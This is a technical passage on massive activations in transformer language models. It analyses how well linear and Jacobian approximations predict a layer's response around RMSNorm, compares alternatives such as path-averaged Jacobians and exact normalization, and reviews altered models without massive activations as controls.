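As of December 2026, no published study seems to have changed a massive activation in steps and compared the layer's response at each step with the Jacobian's prediction. The experiments described earlier deleted these values, shrank them or replaced them with their means, but measured perplexity, accuracy or attention instead of a layer's response.

The departure scales of 5 and 9 per cent calculated earlier come from the RMSNorm formula, so they apply only to normalization. A complete layer could depart from its linear prediction at a smaller or larger scale, depending on how the attention and feed-forward blocks use the normalized vector.

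The simplest version of the missing test would take little compute, because a tester can run each layer on the first token's vector alone. Testing ten step sizes in each of 32 layers would take 320 single-layer runs on one token. Measuring the effect on later tokens would require the full text.

The standard deviation can't always serve as the unit for the step. When a model's texts always begin with the same start token, that token's massive activations are identical in every text, apart from rounding, so their standard deviation is zero. In that case, the tester should report the fraction of the massive activations removed. Any change to these activations, however small, is outside the range that real texts produce. Massive activations at later spike tokens, such as the first period in LLaMA2-7B, can still vary with the preceding text.

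An early response would suggest that the layer uses the ordinary part of the normalized vector, while a response that appears only near complete deletion would suggest that it uses the massive activations.

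## What to use where the linear model fails

If a layer departs from its linear model within the range that matters, a tester can often keep part of the model by linearizing less of the layer. The five main options range from holding the massive activations fixed to running the layer on the perturbed input. Removing both massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B example is a hard case for all five, because it increases the normalized ordinary part by a factor of 93.

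### Holding the massive activations at their means

Split a spike token's vector into its massive activations m and its ordinary part u. Replace m with its mean over spike tokens, m̄, and linearize only in u:

c(m̄ + u + δ) ≈ c(m̄ + u) + Jδ, where δ is zero in the massive dimensions

Here c is what the layer's blocks add to the stream, and J is the Jacobian of c at m̄ + u. This model takes no more compute than the ordinary linear model. It works well for noise and edits in the ordinary entries, because the massive activations keep the divisor in RMSNorm almost constant. Any remaining error comes mostly from the attention weights and the feed-forward block.

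Using the mean adds a small error of its own. If a text's massive activations are one standard deviation from their means, the normalized ordinary part is wrong by about 5.5 per cent, however small δ is. This error is zero when every text begins with the same start token, because the massive activations there never vary.

This model can't predict the effect of changing the massive activations. It predicts that removing them changes nothing, which is worse than the doubling that the full Jacobian predicts. It also doesn't help in the layer that creates these activations, because they are not yet in that layer's input.

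### Computing the normalization exactly

Write B for a block as a function of its normalized input x = Norm(h), and J_B for the Jacobian of B at x. The prediction is then

B(Norm(h + δ)) ≈ B(x) + J_B (Norm(h + δ) − x)

The only extra computation is one normalization per perturbation. A layer normalizes twice, so the tester predicts the attention output, adds it to h + δ, normalizes the sum exactly, and then applies the linear model of the feed-forward block.

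Computing the normalization exactly removes its error for perturbations of any size, but J_B can still fail. Removing the massive activations moves the normalized vector, which has length 64, by a distance of 90. In the earlier softmax example, the sink had 0.95 of the attention and removal lowered its score by 10. Exact normalization gives the correct drop in score, but a linear model of softmax then leaves the sink with 0.48 of the attention instead of 0.001. This prediction is still poor, though better than that of the full Jacobian, which predicts almost no change.

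A tester can compute softmax exactly too, and then SiLU. Each step removes one source of error and leaves less of the layer linear.

### Separating length from direction

RMSNorm discards the length of h, apart from the tiny effect of ε. A tester can therefore describe a perturbation by how much it changes the length and by the angle θ through which it turns the vector. The change in length affects only what the skip connection carries. The normalized vector, before the gain, moves along a circle:

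Norm(h + δ) = √d (ĥ cos θ + v̂ sin θ) ≈ √d (ĥ + θv̂)

where ĥ is h divided by its length, v̂ is the perpendicular direction of the turn, and θ is in radians. The approximation on the right is linear in the angle.

For small turns, predicting from the angle is no more accurate than using the ordinary linear model, but for large turns it is much more accurate. If a perturbation is perpendicular to h and ten times as long, the normalized vector moves by 86. The Jacobian predicts 640, while the prediction from the angle is 94.

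*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a single entry can grow very large with little effect on what the next block computes. This holds only once the entry dominates the vector, because until then its growth also changes the vector's direction.

Removing the massive activations changes the vector's length and direction far more than natural variation does. When both activations shrink by one standard deviation, the vector gets 5.5 per cent shorter and turns by 0.04 degrees. Removing both reduces the vector to 1/93 of its original length and turns it by 89.4 degrees.

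### Averaging the Jacobian along the path

The Jacobian at the starting point fails because the derivative changes on the way to the perturbed input. Averaging the derivative along the way gives the exact response:

c(h + δ) − c(h) = J̄δ, where J̄ = ∫₀¹ J(h + sδ) ds

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, a layer's response to a perturbation δ is the integral of J(h + sδ)δ from s = 0 to s = 1. Szymkowiak and colleagues use this integral, treating J(h + sδ)δ as a velocity, to explain why a response is longer or shorter than its linear prediction. The response can be longer only if the average squared speed along the path is higher than the squared speed at the start, because changes in the velocity's direction always shorten it.

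J̄ is exact only for the perturbation that defines the path, so a different δ needs a new average. The tester also has to approximate the integral with a finite number of points, which the massive activations make unusually difficult. In the removal example, about 90 per cent of the ordinary part's growth happens in the last tenth of the path.

| Method | Growth of the normalized ordinary part | Largest normalized entry |
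|---|---|---|
| True result of removal | 93 | 0 |
| Jacobian at the starting point | 2.0 | 55.1 |
| Massive activations held at their means | 1.0 | 55.1 |
| Exact normalization | 93 | 0 |
| Linear in the angle | 146 | 54.2 |
| Path average, 1 point | 5.0 | 55.1 |
| Path average, 10 points | 47 | 50.1 |
| Path average, 100 points | 97 | 0.4 |
| Path average, 1,000 points | 93 | 0.0 |
| Path average, 4 points at equal angles | 93 | −0.4 |

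With ten points, each at the middle of an equal segment of the path, the average still misses half of the growth. Four points are enough if they are spaced by angle, because the normalized vector then moves at a constant speed. But all four lie where the tester has already removed about 95 per cent or more of the massive activations, and the rest of the layer may change fastest somewhere else. A tester should therefore add points until the result stops changing.

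The path also needs a sensible starting point. A vector of zeros, which many attribution methods use, is a poor choice because the line from zero to h changes only the vector's length, which RMSNorm discards. With ε = 10⁻⁵, 99 per cent of the change in the spike token's normalized vector happens in the first 0.05 per cent of that line. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) integrated gradients separately through the attention and feed-forward parts of each BERT layer and compared the combined result with an integral through the whole layer. The agreement depended mainly on the starting point for attention.

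### Running the perturbed layer

The simplest way to find the total response to a perturbation δ is to run the layer on h + δ and subtract the original contribution, which gives c(h + δ) − c(h). This is exact apart from rounding and includes every nonlinearity. Each perturbation needs one run, which takes less compute than a single Jacobian-vector product, so a path average would always take more.

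For example, *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the change in a token's predicted probability among the layers by integrating through the final normalization and softmax. Each layer's integral equals the difference between the probabilities at its two ends. Subtracting these end values was exact up to rounding, while summing gradients at m points gave an error of order 1/m. Gradients are still useful for finer questions, such as how much of a response comes from each entry of δ.

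A stored Jacobian saves computation only when there are many perturbations. A layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 200 million weights, so multiplying by a stored 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about a twelfth as much arithmetic as running the layer on one token. But building the matrix takes 4,096 Jacobian-vector products, so it saves computation only after several thousand perturbations. For a single layer, the better reason to use a linear model is to get the matrix itself, which running the perturbed layer does not provide.

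### Models without massive activations as controls

A layer may look linear at a spike token only because the massive activations shrink every perturbation that reaches the blocks. Repeating the test on a similar model without massive activations can check this. A much smaller departure scale in that model would suggest that they caused the apparent linearity.

Two groups have trained suitable pairs of models. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

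| Group | Change to the model | Largest activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | None | 6,000 | Loss 1.964 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Pointwise function instead of RMSNorm | 73 | Loss 2.216 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Gated attention | 2,800 | Loss 1.957 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | Loss 1.951 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | None | 3,818 | Perplexity 10.1 |
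| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Extra normalization of each block's output | 520 | Perplexity 9.8 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | Perplexity 10.0 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Pointwise function instead of RMSNorm | 153 | Perplexity 10.0 |

The pointwise function, γ tanh(αx) + β, is applied to each entry separately, so a massive activation can't rescale the other entries. Qiu and colleagues report that using this function raised the loss by 0.259, but the losses they print differ by 0.252, and 0.259 is the gap to the model with gated attention. They take the increase as evidence that models need outliers for rescaling, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the function didn't hurt performance.

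Different learning rates may explain the conflict. Without gated attention, Qiu and colleagues' pointwise model trained successfully only at a rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of their baseline's rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline, so the instability may never have appeared in their pointwise model. If so, the pointwise function limits the learning rate more than it limits the model's final quality.

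Shrinking the largest activations does not always make them small enough for a control. If the massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B example shrank in proportion until the largest was 430, the error from normalization would reach 10 per cent at a perturbation length of 101 instead of 600, but 101 is still three times the length of the ordinary part. Gated normalization also multiplies the normalized vector by a new nonlinear function of that vector, which could change the layer's linearity for reasons unrelated to the massive activations.

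Large values can also move to where a tester isn't measuring. Qiu and colleagues multiplied the stream by a learned vector just before RMSNorm, which lowered the peak from 2,800 to 640. In a larger model with the same change, one entry of the learned vector reached 7.19, so RMSNorm could still receive an outlier that was less visible in the stream. A tester should measure the vector after this multiplication, since that is the one RMSNorm divides.

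#### Explicit attention biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 model without changing its normalization. They gave each attention head a learned key k′ and value v′ that don't belong to any token:

Attention = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A head can attend to k′ to produce a constant output, so it doesn't require a constant spike token. The trained model with explicit biases performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and one with an added sink token, but it was the only one of the three without massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually with depth.

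This is the cleanest control here because normalization and the feed-forward blocks keep their usual form. Its main weakness is that Sun, Chen and colleagues tested it only on a small GPT-2.

#### A second residual channel

Vemula's models with a protected answer channel would be a poor control, because a large value reappeared in that channel. In the 290-million-parameter model, the channel's largest dimension was 7.0 times the median dimension, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. That dimension was 3.36 times as large at the start token as on average. Increasing the penalty for writing to the channel sixfold raised this ratio to 4.69.

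Vemula concludes that massive activations are functional, but the standard model's largest dimension was only 1.01 times as large at the start token as on average, so it resembles an outlier dimension more than a massive activation. The experiment shows that a large value can reappear in a new channel, but it is weaker evidence that the model rebuilt the same feature.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

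Another group of altered models does not normalize activations. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 small with a constant, which makes the layer linear up to a fixed offset. Replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably. Replacing one layer at a time, with about 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, gave a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm. The first token needed its own, larger constant until near the end of fine-tuning.

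*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) extends LayerNorm removal to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and tests two linear attribution methods on GPT-2 small.

Direct logit attribution estimates how much an attention head's output contributes directly to a token's score. It keeps the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed, as the detached Jacobian does. Its average error was 49 per cent of the true effect in the original model, 58 per cent in a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm and zero in the model without LayerNorm, where the path from a head to the score is linear. The 49 per cent error comes from keeping the divisor fixed, so it does not measure how accurate the true Jacobian would be.

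Attribution patching, which uses the true gradient, showed no significant improvement. Baroni and colleagues tested it on the residual stream before each layer, using 480 prompts, and concluded that its errors probably come from other nonlinearities. The paired prompts differed in the order of their names, so the test probably never changed the first token's massive activations.

Removing LayerNorm also kept the first token's vector from growing unusually long. In GPT-2 Medium, its length stayed between about 300 and 500 without LayerNorm but grew to 3,600 in the models with it. A difference in linearity between the two groups of models could therefore come from either the missing normalization or the shorter first-token vector.

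More recent work suggests that the method is not specific to GPT-2's original training. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out the internal normalization while training models with 1 to 30 million parameters, which raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. They kept the final normalization because without it a model can lower its loss by lengthening its last vector, which raises its confidence. Vector length matters in a model without normalization, so a tester cannot ignore it.

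*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalization layers in a GPT-2-sized model, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. When the replacements were merged into the neighbouring weights, bfloat16 rounding made the outputs seem to change a lot. Comparisons between an original and an altered model therefore need the same precision checks as a test of linearity.

### Why a changed model does not validate the original

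Two models can perform almost equally well but still have very different Jacobians. The functions x and x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes at zero are 1 and 2. So a similar loss is no evidence that a linear model of one network also describes the other.

Training can also compensate for a change to the model. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) found that the matrices that read the residual stream often give unusually small weights to dimensions with very large values. In a model with 1.28 billion parameters, in the layer where these weights were smallest, the value matrix's squared weights for these dimensions were typically about a third of the average. Forcing the value matrix to read all dimensions equally reduced the largest activation only from 2,270 to about 2,100, and the small weights remained in the query and feed-forward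 matrices. Forcing the feed-forward matrices to read all dimensions equally instead reduced it to 681, but the value and query matrices kept their small weights. Each altered model had learned different weights, with different derivatives.

Heimersheim's layer-by-layer replacement of LayerNorm in GPT-2 worked only because fine-tuning adjusted the model's other weights along the way. The result shows that a language model can work without LayerNorm, but not that LayerNorm was nearly linear in the original. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings from the altered model apply to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using such models as substitutes.

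Altered models are better used to suggest causes, which a tester can then check in the original model. For example, the attribution patching result suggests that normalization causes little of the error in GPT-2 small. To check this, a tester could keep the original weights, compute every normalization exactly, linearize the rest, and measure how much of the error remains.
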